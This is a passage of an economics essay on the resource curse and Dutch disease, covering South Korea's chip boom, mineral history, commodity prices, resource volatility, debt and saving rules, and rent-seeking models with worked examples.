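Corden and Neary wrote that their analysis applies equally when the booming sector is not extractive, and gave the examples of Ireland, Japan and Switzerland, where technologically advanced industries had displaced older ones. South Korea now has a much bigger boom of this kind. Samsung Electronics and SK hynix make memory chips, which AI data centres need in large numbers. The country exported $56.4 billion of chips in October 2026, nearly 260% more than a year earlier and almost half of all its exports (The Korea Times,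 *Korea's chip export boom increasingly reliant on US-led supply chain*, 2026). IT manufacturing grew from 9% of GDP in 2025 to 16.4% in the first quarter of 2026 (Lim and Lee, *Chips lift growth to 3.3%*, 2026).

Much of Korea's chip boom comes from higher prices, as in an oil boom. Chip prices in the first quarter were 92.5% higher than a year before. Over the same period, Korea's output rose by 3.8%, while its gross domestic income, which accounts for how much its exports can buy abroad, rose by 13.2%. Kim (2026), in *Chips will lift domestic demand too*, reports that the gap was the widest since records began in 1960.

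Those figures come from a Bank of Korea study published on 19 July 2026, whose title translates as *Why Is This Improvement in the Terms of Trade Different?* (The terms of trade are export prices relative to import prices.) The central bank warned that a long boom could bring a "semiconductor Dutch disease", as capital and labour gather in one industry and the others become less competitive. It also pointed out, according to The Korea Times' *Chip-driven growth could fuel Dutch disease risks*, that chipmakers import about 60% of their manufacturing equipment, so less of their investment reaches other Korean firms.

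The Bank was warning about the future. In 2026 Korea showed few symptoms of Dutch disease, and the won was weakening, whereas the disease strengthens a currency. Lim (2026) reports in *July terms of trade improve by a record margin* that Korean export prices in July were 49.1% higher than a year earlier in won but only 37.8% higher in the currencies of the contracts. Together, these figures imply that foreign currency cost about 8% more won than it had a year before, and a weaker won helps Korea's other exporters.

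A country's real exchange rate can rise while its currency falls, if the prices of services climb faster than those of traded goods. Inflation in Korea was above the Bank of Korea's 2% target, and *Further rate hikes hinge on chip boom's impact on inflation* (Lee, 2026) lists housing prices among the Bank's worries. But import prices in won had risen by 18.7% in the year to July, a figure that includes oil, which the war in the Middle East had made more expensive. The prices of services such as haircuts and building work would have had to rise very fast to outpace those of traded goods, and inflation would then have been much worse than the Bank described.

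Other exporting industries were not all shrinking either. In August the Korea Development Institute (KDI), a state think tank, reported in its monthly *KDI Economic Trends* (2026) that output had rebounded in most manufacturing industries, including cars and machinery. By November it was reporting large increases in exports of steel, other metals and electronic equipment. Many of these goods also go into data centres, so their exports may fall along with chip exports if AI investment slows, but for now the boom is helping these industries grow.

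The resource movement effect of Korea's chip boom is small when measured in workers. Samsung and SK hynix together sold 3.2 times as much in the first half of 2026 as in the first half of 2023, but their staff grew by only 6%, from 156,000 to 165,000. These figures are from a Bank of Korea study described in Hong (2026), *A 'concentrated boom' in chips*. Those 9,000 extra jobs can't have left the rest of Korean industry short of workers.

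Chip workers' pay is a better reason for concern. The Bank estimates that bonuses for 2026 will average 570 million won per employee at SK hynix and 510 million in Samsung's chip division, more than ten times what an average Korean earns in a year. Other industries may struggle to keep their best engineers. Investment is also concentrating in chips, with IT accounting for 46% of equipment investment in manufacturing.

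The spending effect has also been weak so far, because little of the money has reached households. The Bank estimates that the boom will add 576 trillion won to the value that Korean firms produce. Of this, 57% stays with companies, 31% goes to the government and 7% goes to households, according to *The 576 trillion won made by the chip boom* (Hong, 2026). Companies are expected to save 81% of their share this year, whereas Corden and Neary assume that a country spends all its income.

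Households spend little of what they gain from rising share prices. The Bank's July study estimated their capital gains on shares in 2025 at more than 400 trillion won, about a quarter of disposable income. It also estimated that better-off households, which own most of the shares, spend about 0.01 won of each extra won of such wealth, compared with 0.14 won for the poorest two fifths.

South Korean household disposable income and consumption both fell in the third quarter of 2026, although GDP grew by 1.0% from the previous quarter, according to Korean newspaper reports collected in Xinhua's *S. Korea's semiconductor boom masks consumption slump amid rate hikes, stock rout* (2026). KDI describes consumption as growing slowly, probably because it compares each quarter with the same one a year earlier. In the Netherlands, by contrast, gas money flowed into public spending and from there into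 the whole economy.

The symptoms could still appear later. Lee (2026), in *BOK sharply upgrades 2027 growth forecast to 4.1% from 2.9%*, reports the view of the Bank of Korea's governor, Shin Hyun-song, that chip earnings should eventually support the wider economy. Service prices and wages may rise, as the theory predicts, if companies spend their savings at home and pay the large bonuses, and the government spends its tax receipts. This will depend partly on how Korea shares the windfall.

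Taiwan has had a similar boom with a different industrial base. A researcher at the Bank of Korea, quoted by Hong, points out that Korea is strong mainly in memory, while Taiwan also designs chips, makes them for other companies, and packages and tests them. Taiwanese chipmakers can therefore get more of what they need at home. In Korea, each 100 won of AI-related exports creates 18.2 won of value in supplying industries, compared with an average of 34.0 won for the five main export industries. Korean chipmakers bought 54.5% of their materials and parts domestically in 2020 and 40.8% in 2024.

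Taiwan's currency, like Korea's, has stayed cheap during an export boom. In 2025 The Economist called Taiwan's case "Formosan flu", after an old name for the island. The cheap currency helps exporters but makes imports more expensive for households.

The more immediate danger for Korea is a fall in chip prices. The Bank has calculated what would happen if AI investment stalled, finance tightened and Chinese firms produced more memory at the same time. Memory prices would be 15% below its main forecast in 2027 and 51% below it in 2028, and growth in 2028 would be 2.1% instead of 3.0% (Hong, 2026, *Growth above 3% next year even with a compound chip shock*). Exports would still be around $900 billion that year. Dependence on chips would hurt Korea in this case even if the chip industry had never drawn workers away from other factories.

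## Why it matters whether a country already has industry

Korean chipmakers buy much of their equipment abroad, so part of their boom benefits foreign suppliers. An oil boom can do even less for the rest of the domestic economy. A country that already makes pumps, pipes and machine tools can sell them to its oil companies, while a country that makes none has to import them. On this explanation of the resource curse, the same oil can strengthen an industrial economy but fail to help a country without industry develop.

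### Linkages and enclaves

The economist Albert Hirschman centred his 1958 theory of development on linkages between a country's industries. A sector's backward linkages are its purchases from other domestic industries, and its forward linkages are its sales to domestic industries that use its product. As Developing Economics' *Hirschman's linkages passé in the age of global production sharing* (2019) explains, he thought a country with little to invest should favour the industries with the strongest linkages, because their growth would make other industries grow too.

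Mines and oil rigs often have weak linkages with the rest of the economy. Economists call such a business an enclave when it employs few local people, imports its equipment and ships its output abroad. American companies once ran Chile's big copper mines this way, bringing in capital and managers and housing the miners in remote company settlements.

Suppose an oilfield costs $24 a barrel to run, and it spends $18 of this locally in a country with industry but only $4 in one without. The rent is the same in both places, so even an oilfield that buys little locally can pay for a lot of roads and schools through its taxes. The extra $14 of local spending is also not all gain, because a welder who leaves a shipyard to weld pipelines at the same wage is no better off. Local spending does more good if it employs people who had no work, or if the suppliers learn to make things they can sell to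 other customers.

*Production Linkages and Regional Development* (Becker, 2026) tests the importance of linkages by comparing two kinds of coal in Germany. Hard coal came from deep mines that needed machinery and engineers, and many industries burned it. Lignite, a brown coal that holds less energy, came from simpler surface mines and went mostly to power stations and home heating. Becker followed county employment from 1849 to 2024. She used the location of coal-bearing rock to identify mining areas, since people may have chosen to dig in places that were already prospering.

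Once large-scale mining began, manufacturing employment rose by about 19% in hard coal regions relative to regions without coal. The growth came from industries that supplied the mines or used the coal. In lignite regions, manufacturing employment fell by about 20%, which is consistent with Dutch disease.

The links between mines and factories also spread the damage when the mines closed. After 1961, manufacturing employment in the hard coal regions fell by about 21% relative to regions without coal, even though mining had left them with a wider range of factories than before. The fall cancelled most of the earlier gain. Lignite regions lost much less when their industry declined. Becker compares regions, so some of the jobs that hard coal attracted might otherwise have gone to other parts of Germany.

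### How the United States came to lead in minerals

The United States is the best-known case of a country that grew rich while using its own minerals. In 1913 it produced 65% of the world's petroleum, according to *Our mineral reserves*, a survey from the period. It also mined about 40% of the world's coal and iron ore and smelted 55% of the world's copper. It had become the world's leading manufacturer at about the same time.

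Geologists at the time attributed this to the country's natural riches. An international report in 1910 estimated that the United States had 22.6% of the world's known iron ore and 70% of the ore still likely to be found. A United Nations survey in 1955 put the American share of known reserves at 8.1%, mainly because people had found huge deposits on other continents.

David and Wright (1996), in *The Origins of American Resource Abundance*, estimated what had been in the ground in 1913 by adding everything Americans had mined since then to the reserves known in 1989. For nearly every major mineral, the American share of world output in 1913 was far above its share of the reserves. Only coal's output had an obvious geological explanation. Europe, the other industrial region, was producing even more relative to its reserves.

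David and Wright conclude that Americans were better at finding and using minerals, and that early finds encouraged more exploration, which led to more finds. Van der Ploeg lists what helped them, including leading schools of mining engineering, good geological knowledge and private mining companies. The federal government also did not claim ultimate title to the minerals, so people who found them could profit.

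Australia took much longer to find its minerals. *Mineral Resources and Economic Development* (Wright and Czelusta, 2004) describes a 1938 government report that warned the country would be importing iron ore in little more than a generation. The government banned exports to conserve its ore. In the 1960s it lifted the ban and encouraged exploration, and by 1967 proven reserves of high-grade ore were more than 40 times what they had been ten years earlier.

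This history weakens the assumption that mineral wealth is a matter of luck. Van der Ploeg and Poelhekke relied on that assumption when they tested the resource curse using the minerals in the ground in 1970. A country that nobody had explored properly would look poor in minerals by their measure.

It is less clear that a poor country could copy the United States today. A government can now hire a foreign company that brings its own geologists. The company gets the oil out of the ground but may teach local people very little.

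### Cheap shipping

American industry also benefited from being close to its raw materials. Suppose a tonne of steel takes two tonnes of ore, and ore costs $30 a tonne to ship overseas. A steel mill beside the mine then saves $60 per tonne of steel compared with a foreign rival. If shipping falls to $5 a tonne, the saving is only $10, and a foreign mill with better machines or more skilled workers can easily make up the difference.

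Sachs and Warner explain the success of Japanese and Korean steelmakers this way. Wright (1990) makes a similar point about the United States in *Origins of American Industrial Success*. He attributes the change in the country's position to the integration of world markets for minerals, not to exhausted mines.

A government can still sell gas or ore to its factories below the world price, but this uses up rent. If the gas would fetch $10 abroad and a local fertiliser plant pays $4, the country gives up $6 to keep the plant going, and has to hope the plant will eventually run without the subsidy.

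### Do raw materials lose value?

A country that exports ore without processing it depends on the price of ore. Prebisch and Singer both expected raw materials to lose value, but for different reasons (Keller, 2026, *Terms of Trade and North-South Relations*). Singer argued that people spend a smaller share of their income on raw materials as they get richer. For example, a family whose income doubles does not drink twice as much coffee. Prebisch argued that strong unions in rich countries kept wages up, and with them the price of manufactured goods.

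Long-run price trends differ by commodity. *From Boom to Bust* (Jacks 2013, since updated) tracks the inflation-adjusted prices of about 40 commodities. Over the long run, crops such as grain, cotton and coffee have become cheaper, oil and gas have become more expensive, and metals have varied, with some rising in price and others falling. Weighting each commodity by the value of its production in 1975, Jacks finds that real prices rose by 47% between 1950 and 2023. An earlier study had found prices falling by about 1% a year since the mid-nineteenth century, but its index left out energy.

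Studies that look further back find more support for Prebisch and Singer. *The Prebisch-Singer Hypothesis* (Harvey, Kellard and colleagues, 2010) examined the prices of 25 commodities over four centuries and found a significant downward trend in eleven, for at least part of the period. Winkelried (2015), however, allowed for long swings in prices and found only limited support for a lasting decline.

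Keller estimates that the export prices of mining products rose by 500% between 1962 and 2025, while prices in general rose by 700%, so mining products lost about a quarter of their value relative to other goods. He calculates that if their relative prices had been 40% higher, sub-Saharan Africa would now own more abroad than it owes. This assumes nothing else would have changed, but customers would probably have bought less metal at higher prices.

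Falling prices are therefore a concern for exporters of cocoa or cotton, not oil, and even for them a lower price need not mean a lower income. If the price of cotton halves while a farmer's harvest triples, the farmer earns 50 percent more.

### Schooling

Resources might also hold a country back by making school less worthwhile. Sachs and Warner describe a simple model in which education makes people better at factory work but not at services. Oil money raises wages in services, so young people skip school and go straight to work there. In a country without oil, they go to school to get factory jobs, and some become teachers. If each graduate is 20% more skilled than his teacher, the fifth generation is about two and a half times as skilled as the first teacher, while skills in the oil country have not grown.

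The weak point is the assumption about services, which include nursing, banking and teaching. An oil country that pays nurses well gives young people a reason to stay in school.

Coal mining drew people away from education. *The European coal curse* (Esposito and Abramson, 2021) compared European regions where coal-bearing rock lies near the surface with other regions of the same countries. Income per head is now at least 10% lower in the former coal regions, and the share of people with a university education is 20% lower. The effect on education is concentrated among men, who did nearly all the mining. In early nineteenth-century England, about one miner in five was literate. From the middle of that century, coal regions gained fewer new universities.

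Esposito and Abramson found no similar effect for oil or gold. This makes sense if the harm came from a large demand for unskilled labour. Britain had 1.2 million coal miners in 1923, whereas an enclave industry such as oil employs few people. It therefore does little for local workers, but it also draws few teenagers out of school.

Fritzsche and Wolf (2023) found in *Fickle Fossils* that coal was an advantage to European regions until cheap oil displaced it in the early 1960s. They attribute all of these regions' remaining lag to education and skills. Becker's regions also grew for decades before the mines closed.

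Comparisons between countries give mixed results on how natural resources affect education. Van der Ploeg reports that countries more dependent on resources tend to enrol fewer children in school and spend less on education, but dependence is also high in countries that are poor for other reasons. Smith found that major oil discoveries increased years of schooling. Diamond-rich Botswana had the world's second-highest public spending on education as a share of national income when van der Ploeg wrote.

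### Indonesia and Malaysia

Indonesia also spent oil income on education, building more than 61,000 primary schools in the 1970s. It devalued its currency in 1978, 1983 and 1986, which helped its non-oil exporters compete, and it began to export more clothing, shoes and plywood. Malaysia, which exported rubber, tin and later oil, opened free-trade zones in the early 1970s. Foreign companies could import parts there duty-free and assemble electronics for export, so Malaysia could start exporting electronics without already having an electronics industry of its own.

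Van der Ploeg cites a count of 65 resource-rich developing countries, of which only Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Botswana managed both long-term investment above 25% of GDP and average growth above 4%. He credits the three Asian countries' success to diversification and industry. They still did less well than Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea, which have few raw materials. Many resource-poor countries would fail the same test, so the count doesn't show that resources held the other 61 back. But Indonesia and Malaysia show that a country can build up industry after it has come to depend on raw materials.

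### Cause, result or sign

Wright and Czelusta suspect that a lack of industry is often just a sign of poverty. Every country exports something, and a country with few skills and little capital will export raw materials. Singapore, which has almost no natural resources, had one of the highest ratios of resource exports to GDP because the measure doesn't subtract the resources it imports. When researchers used net resource exports per worker, the harmful effect of resources on growth disappeared.

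*Natural resource curse versus Dutch disease* argues that resource wealth keeps a country from developing industry, and that the lack of industry leads to bad government. In this account, resource exports keep the currency permanently too strong for factories to compete, and without factories the country never develops the institutions that grow up with them. This reverses the usual claim that weak institutions turn resources into a curse. The article reviews earlier work and builds theoretical models, but does not test whether the weak institutions or the lack of industry came first.

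Molla, Levin and Weber (2026), in *Institutional dynamics produce resource curse traps*, built a mathematical model in which extraction weakens public institutions, so less of the revenue reaches schools, roads and other services. Without these, other industries fail to grow, and the region relies even more on extraction. In the model, a region that starts with skilled people and strong community ties can escape this cycle and diversify, while one that starts with little of either gets stuck. A fall in commodity prices can push even a diversified region into the same cycle.

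Molla told Princeton's Andlinger Center that the trap depends on this "leakage" between resource wealth and public investment. The model therefore shows how a trap could work if extraction weakens institutions, but not how many places are in one. It also suggests that a large enough investment in skills, infrastructure and community life could be a way out.

Smith found that oil raised incomes in poorer countries but not in the OECD, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that starting out poor prevents a country from benefiting. But a country can become a third richer from oil alone while its people learn no new trade, and it will then have little else to sell when the price of oil falls.

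## Price swings, borrowing and resource income that is not saved

When the oil price falls, a government's oil income usually falls by more, because the income comes from rent. At the field with a full cost of $24 a barrel, a 38% drop in the price, from $64 to $40, cuts the rent by 60%. A government that gets half its revenue from this rent loses 30% of its revenue, even if the field pumps as much oil as before. About a decade ago, ten of 24 resource-rich developing countries with reliable figures got more than half of their public revenue from resources.

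A careful government could save in good years and draw on the savings in bad ones. Many governments instead treat a high price as permanent and start projects that they have to abandon when the price falls.

### Unstable growth

Van der Ploeg and Poelhekke (2008), in *Volatility and the Natural Resource Curse*, ranked countries by their exports of fuels, metals and farm goods as a share of GDP between 1970 and 2003. The most dependent quarter grew more slowly and much less steadily than the least dependent quarter.

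| | Least dependent quarter | Most dependent quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Resource exports as a share of GDP | 3.4% | 34.7% |
| Average yearly growth per person | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| Typical swing in yearly growth (standard deviation) | 2.8 points | 7.4 points |
| Typical swing in government's share of GDP | 2.4 points | 4.7 points |

These averages don't show whether the swings slowed growth. Van der Ploeg and Poelhekke ran a regression like Sachs and Warner's on 58 countries. A country with resource exports worth 40% of GDP grew about one percentage point a year more slowly than a country with none. When they added the size of each country's growth swings to the regression, this gap shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant.

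Their main model has two parts, which they estimated together for 62 countries. One predicts each country's growth, and the other predicts how far its growth typically strays from that prediction, a distance they call σ. As in their later study, exporting fuels and metals helps growth directly but harms it through instability. One extra percentage point of GDP in fuel and metal exports therefore changes yearly growth, in percentage points, by

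0.050 − 0.787 × σ

where a σ of 0.05 means that growth typically strays by five percentage points. In a group made up of South Korea, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand, σ averaged 0.034, so exports worth another 10% of GDP would add about 0.23 points to yearly growth. In a country with a σ of 0.09, they would take away about 0.21 points.

The effect turns negative when σ passes 0.064. Van der Ploeg and Poelhekke later estimated this turning point at only 0.0245, so the number of countries that lose from their resources is very uncertain. The direct gain of 0.050 is also only weakly significant.

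They then compared the four Asian countries with six resource exporters in Africa: Algeria, the Republic of Congo, Ghana, Malawi, Togo and Zambia. The African countries grew 3.8 points a year more slowly, and their σ was 2.6 points higher, which by these estimates lowered their growth by about 2.5 points a year. (The paper gives 2.98, which does not match its own inputs.) Fuel and metal exports added only 0.4 points to the African σ, while barriers to trade added 1.4, distance from navigable water 0.9 and a lack of bank lending 0.5. (Each figure comes from changing one thing at a time, so they add up to more than 2.6.) Fuel and metal exports therefore explain little of the instability that may account for much of these countries' slow growth.

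Price swings could slow growth by leaving firms short of cash. Suppose a firm can finish a product in any year in which it has $100,000 available. With a steady $110,000 a year, it finishes one every year. If its cash alternates between $160,000 and $60,000, the average is the same, but it finishes a product only every other year, unless a bank lends it the missing $40,000. But people in an unstable economy may save more, which would pay for more investment, so we can't tell from theory alone whether instability helps or harms growth.

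Van der Ploeg and Poelhekke found that swings in mineral exports destabilized growth less in countries where banks lent more. But in a companion paper, *The Volatility Curse* (2009), they found that well-developed financial systems magnified the effect of short-term swings in the ratio of export prices to import prices.

### Borrowing against high prices

Banks also lend to governments, and they did so eagerly in the 1970s, when the prices of oil and metals were high. Manzano and Rigobon (2001), in *Resource Curse or Debt Overhang?*, argue that the slow growth Sachs and Warner found was mostly the result of this lending. (A debt overhang is a debt so large that repaying it holds back the economy.)

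They first compared 74 countries over the 1970s and 1980s combined and found, as Sachs and Warner had, that resource exporters grew more slowly. Then they treated the two decades separately and compared each country with itself. A country did not grow more slowly in whichever decade it began with larger resource exports.

Manzano and Rigobon also studied fuel and mineral exporters in a sample of 58 countries, taking each decade separately. These exporters did not grow significantly more slowly than other countries in the 1970s. In the 1980s, growth was 1.4 percentage points a year slower for every 10% of GDP that a country had exported in fuel and minerals in 1970. When they added developing countries' debt in 1981 to the formula, this gap shrank to 0.3 points and was no longer significant, while a debt of 50% of national income went with growth 2.6 points slower.

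Manzano and Rigobon infer that lenders had treated oil and copper as an unwritten guarantee of repayment. Then the price of copper fell by a third between 1980 and 1985, and oil prices stopped climbing and later dropped. Lenders would no longer extend the loans, so governments had to devalue their currencies and cut back to repay them. Manzano and Rigobon compare this with the property bubbles in New England and Thailand, where lenders also relied on an asset whose price had risen too far.

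Their debt measure has two weaknesses. They set it to zero for rich countries, so it partly just separates rich countries from poor ones. And because they divide debt by national income, a country whose economy was already shrinking looks more indebted. Also, if oil is what allowed governments to borrow so much, then debt is one of the ways the curse works, and an oil exporter could avoid it by borrowing less.

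Venezuela has twice borrowed heavily during an oil boom and run into financial trouble after prices fell. After the oil price rise of 1973–74, its government borrowed abroad to build up state industries, even though its oil income was high. Prices weakened in the early 1980s, and in February 1983 the government had to devalue the currency. During the next long boom, which ended in 2014, the government and the state oil company, PDVSA, sold tens of billions of dollars of bonds. The oil price then halved within months, and Venezuela defaulted in 2017.

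Venezuela was still in default in November 2026, when the government put its debts at $237.5 billion, or about 242% of GDP, according to EconoTimes' *Venezuela Plans Debt Restructuring as Burden Reaches $237.5 Billion* (2026). Bonds sold abroad account for about $110 billion of this, including $46 billion of unpaid interest. If Venezuela sold all of the roughly 1.2 million barrels it pumps each day at $90 a barrel, it would take in about $39 billion a year. Its debts therefore equal about six years of oil sales, before production costs.

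Oil prices don't fully explain this, because every exporter faced the same fall in 2014 and few defaulted. Venezuela's output also collapsed, from about three million barrels a day in the late 1990s to one million in 2025. PDVSA had invested too little for years, and the United States imposed sanctions on it in 2019. The government now hopes to reach 2.9 million barrels a day by 2036. It has signed 84 oil and gas deals, but output has barely risen so far, as Silva Santos (2026) reports in *Venezuela Says It Has Signed 84 Oil Deals*.

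Acting president Delcy Rodríguez told parliament that she wanted an "amicable" settlement with creditors and would not sell national assets to pay them, according to Infobae's *Venezuela busca un acuerdo con sus acreedores para reestructurar su deuda externa* (2026). Keeping the oil may make lenders more nervous. Hamann, Restrepo and Mendoza found that pumping more oil makes a country a safer borrower, but having more oil in the ground makes it a riskier one, because it can cope better if lenders stop lending to it. Venezuela has the world's largest proven reserves but pumps little oil.

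### Making the income last

Oil money runs out even if prices hold. A country that sells a barrel and spends the proceeds can consume more this year but is left with less wealth. In 1977 the Canadian economist John Hartwick showed that a country can keep its consumption steady for ever while using up a resource, if it invests all the rent in other capital, such as machines, roads and schools. Economists call this investment policy the Hartwick rule.

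The permanent-income rule is less strict. A country works out what its future oil income is worth today and spends only the yearly return on that sum. Suppose the oil will bring in $10 billion a year for 20 years, and savings earn 4% a year after inflation. The income is worth

$10bn × (1 − 1.04⁻²⁰) ÷ 0.04 = $136bn

today, and 4% of $136 billion is about $5.4 billion. The country can spend that much every year for ever. It saves the other $4.6 billion a year while the oil lasts, and by the time the oil runs out, its savings and the interest on them have reached $136 billion.

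The table compares this with spending everything at once, and with investing all $10 billion each year and spending only what the investments earn.

| | Spend everything | Permanent-income rule | Invest all the rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending in year 1 | $10bn | $5.4bn | $0 |
| Spending in year 10 | $10bn | $5.4bn | $3.6bn |
| Spending in year 20 | $10bn | $5.4bn | $7.6bn |
| Spending every year after that | $0 | $5.4bn | $8bn |
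| Savings when the oil runs out | $0 | $136bn | $200bn |

Neither way of saving is obviously right for a poor country. Collier, van der Ploeg and colleagues (2010), in *Managing Resource Revenues in Developing Economies*, argue that a country short of capital should put investment at home first. If new roads and power lines earn 10% a year, $4.6 billion spent on them yields $460 million a year, compared with $184 million from foreign bonds at 4%. Collier and colleagues would still keep some money abroad so that building can continue when prices fall, and would raise consumption only cautiously.

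Van der Ploeg and Venables, in *Harnessing Windfall Revenues*, add that more of the extra consumption should go to people alive now. Their descendants will probably be richer, and $100 matters more to a family that can't afford enough food.

Many exporters have saved far too little, whichever rule is best. In a 2005 World Bank paper, Kirk Hamilton, Giovanni Ruta and Liaila Tajibaeva calculated how much capital 70 countries would have had by 2000 if they had followed the Hartwick rule for the previous 30 years. Gabon, Trinidad and Tobago and Venezuela would have had about as much capital per person as South Korea, and Nigeria would have had five times as much as it actually had.

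This assumes that the extra investment would have been useful. Much of the factory capacity that Nigeria built, for example, stood idle. A government can nominally follow the Hartwick rule by building a steelworks that never makes steel, and Collier and his colleagues' advice to invest at home carries the same risk.

### Before the oil flows

Spending often rises before there is any oil to sell. In *News Shocks in Open Economies*, Arezki, Ramey and Sheng (2016) studied discoveries of giant fields (at least 500 million barrels of recoverable oil or the equivalent in gas), using data on up to 180 countries from 1970 to 2012. Production typically began four to six years after a discovery, and the median discovery was worth about 9% of the country's GDP.

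Companies began investing in the new fields soon after news of the discovery, and the country's saving rate fell. The current account, roughly a country's income from abroad minus its spending there, fell for the first five years and then rose sharply, peaking about eight years after the discovery. GDP did not increase until after five years, and the share of people in work fell slightly and stayed low for more than a decade.

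Norway did the same thing on a larger scale. It borrowed heavily to develop its North Sea fields, and its current account deficit approached 15% of GDP in 1977. Once oil exports grew rapidly, saving rose and the deficit shrank. Borrowing before oil production begins is therefore not a mistake in itself.

The oil may turn out to be worth less than the country expected when it borrowed. Suppose the $10 billion a year starts only five years after the discovery. At discovery, that future income is worth $112 billion, so under the permanent-income rule the country can spend $4.5 billion a year straight away. By the time the oil flows, the country owes $24 billion. If the oil then brings in only $5 billion a year, it is worth $68 billion, or $44 billion after the debt, which supports spending of $1.75 billion a year. The country has to cut this spending by about 60%, although it followed the rule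 exactly.

In *Evidence for a Presource Curse?*, Cust and Mihalyi (2017) looked for harm in these early years by comparing the International Monetary Fund's five-year growth forecasts with actual growth. They used 3,781 yearly observations from 185 countries, of which 285 came within two years after a giant discovery. After a discovery, growth fell short of the forecast by 0.83 percentage points a year more than it otherwise did. This extra shortfall was 1.7 points for a country's first giant discovery and 0.6 for later ones, though both figures are only weakly significant.

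Growth itself hardly changed on average, so the gap between forecast and actual growth came mostly from higher forecasts. Arezki and colleagues found no rise in GDP for five years, so the IMF may have expected the benefits too early. Cust and Mihalyi reply that if over-optimistic forecasts were the cause, the gap should appear in all countries. Instead, it was 1.35 percentage points in countries whose rulers had faced few checks on their power in 1980, and small and statistically insignificant where checks had been stronger.

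In the countries with weak checks, actual growth also fell, by about 0.8 percentage points a year. This is some evidence of real harm, but the result is only weakly significant. Forecasters may also make bigger mistakes in countries whose governments disclose less. Cust and Mihalyi found no lasting effect of discoveries on growth over 15 years or more.

Their best-known example is Mozambique, which found large gas fields in 2009 and 2010. The IMF forecast growth of 7.8% a year for 2012–16, but growth had fallen to 3.3% by 2016. State-backed companies had also borrowed about $2 billion, much of it in secret, and donors cut off aid when the loans were revealed in 2016. Ghana and Brazil, the other two examples, fit less well because Ghana was pumping oil by the end of 2010 and both countries also suffered when commodity prices fell in 2014.

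Optimistic forecasts may encourage borrowing. Cust and Mihalyi found that higher IMF forecasts improved a country's credit score, even after accounting for its past growth. Hopes of oil may also do damage. Cust and Mihalyi cite research on two countries that had made no major find, Madagascar and São Tomé and Príncipe, where the expectation of oil led to demands for more spending and to worse government.

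## Rent-seeking: when fighting over resource income pays better than producing

Where oil brings in money, people can make a living by competing for it. A businessman can run a bakery, or he can court the official who hands out import licences. If the licences pay better, the country loses a bakery and gains nothing, because the oil money was coming in anyway.

In *Institutions and the Resource Curse* (2006), Mehlum, Moene and Torvik argue that oil helps some countries and harms others because institutions determine whether fighting over resource income pays better than producing.

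### Producers and grabbers

Their model has a fixed number of entrepreneurs, N, who share a resource rent, R. Each entrepreneur either runs a firm or becomes a "grabber", who only pursues the rent. Grabbers might be political insiders, corrupt officials or warlords. Producers get some of the rent too, for instance through public contracts and subsidies.

Lambda (λ) is the amount of rent a producer gets for each dollar that a grabber gets. Grabbers take all the rent when λ = 0, while at λ = 1 a producer gets as much as a grabber, so nobody gains by closing a firm to become a grabber. Honest courts and officials raise λ.

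Suppose a country has 100 entrepreneurs and λ is 0.4. When all of them produce, each firm earns $750,000 in profit, or $75 million in total. The rent is $25 million, so each producer also gets $250,000 of rent, for an income of $1 million. An entrepreneur who closed his firm to grab rent would get about $620,000, so he keeps it open.

If the rent rises to $75 million, each producer has $1.5 million, but a lone grabber would get about $1.85 million. Entrepreneurs start to close their firms. The value of λ at which they are just willing to go on producing is

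λ* = R ÷ (R + Nπ(N))

where π(N) is the profit per firm when everyone produces, so Nπ(N) is the $75 million. With a rent of $25 million, λ* is 25 ÷ 100 = 0.25, and the country's 0.4 is good enough. With a rent of $75 million, λ* is 75 ÷ 150 = 0.5, and it is not.

The threshold λ* is the rent's share of entrepreneurs' total earnings, so it depends on how much other business a country has. That makes it closer to resource dependence than to abundance. If the country had 200 entrepreneurs, their profits would be at least $150 million, λ* would be no more than 0.33, and nobody would grab.

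### How more rent can mean less income

When firms close, those that remain earn less. Mehlum and colleagues assume that each modern firm has fixed costs and sells to people whose incomes come partly from other firms, so it loses customers whenever another firm closes. If profit has fallen to $643,000 per firm by the time half the firms have closed, a producer and a grabber each have an income of $1.07 million, and nobody wants to switch.

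| Rent | λ* | Entrepreneurs still producing | Profits from production | Entrepreneurs' total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25m | 0.25 | 100 | $75m | $100m |
| $50m | 0.40 | 100 | $75m | $125m |
| $75m | 0.50 | 50 | $32m | $107m |

When rent rises from $25 million to $50 million, total income rises by the full $25 million. The next $25 million of rent reduces profit by $43 million, so total income falls by $18 million. The whole loss comes from firms that people have stopped running, since nobody in the model wastes or destroys any of the rent.

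The loss is this large only because each firm's profit depends on how many other firms there are. If each firm kept earning $750,000 however many others there were, about 67 entrepreneurs would keep producing and total income would stay at $125 million, because the lost profits would exactly cancel the extra rent.

Entrepreneurs in this example still earn more than the $75 million they would earn with no resources. At λ = 0, however, any rent leaves them with less than they would have without it.

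Better institutions would also make the grabbers richer. If λ rose from 0.4 to 0.5, all 100 entrepreneurs would produce, and each would have $1.5 million instead of $1.07 million. But a grabber who reopens his firm on his own gains nothing, and the model includes no way for them to agree to change the rules.

### What the growth data show

Mehlum and colleagues tested the idea on Sachs and Warner's data. They took the 42 countries whose resource exports were worth more than 10% of GDP and split them in half by the quality of their institutions. They measured quality with an index from 0 to 1 that averages five scores: rule of law, quality of the civil service, corruption, the risk that a government will seize property, and the risk that it will break contracts.

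In the half of countries with worse institutions, the slope of growth against resource exports was −8.46, so growth was about 0.85 percentage points a year slower for each extra 10% of GDP in resource exports. In the half with better institutions, the slope was −0.92 and not statistically significant.

They then used all 87 countries for which they had data, and controlled for income in 1965, openness to trade and investment. They added an interaction term, which is resource exports multiplied by the institutions score, so that the effect of resources could vary with institutions. One extra unit of resource exports (100% of GDP) changed yearly growth, in percentage points, by

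−14.34 + 15.40 × institutions score

The interaction between resource wealth and institutional quality was significant, with a t-statistic of 2.4. The estimated harm from resources disappears at an institutional quality score of 0.93 (14.34 ÷ 15.40), which 15 of the 87 countries reached, all of them rich. When Mehlum and colleagues counted only minerals, which are easier to loot than farmland, the threshold fell to 0.60, and 33 countries passed it.

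The table gives the effect on yearly growth, in percentage points, of an extra 10% of national income from resources in four of the countries.

| | Institutions score | All resource exports | Minerals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 0.31 | −0.96 | −0.86 |
| Venezuela | 0.56 | −0.57 | −0.12 |
| Botswana | 0.70 | −0.36 | +0.29 |
| Norway | 0.96 | +0.04 | +1.05 |

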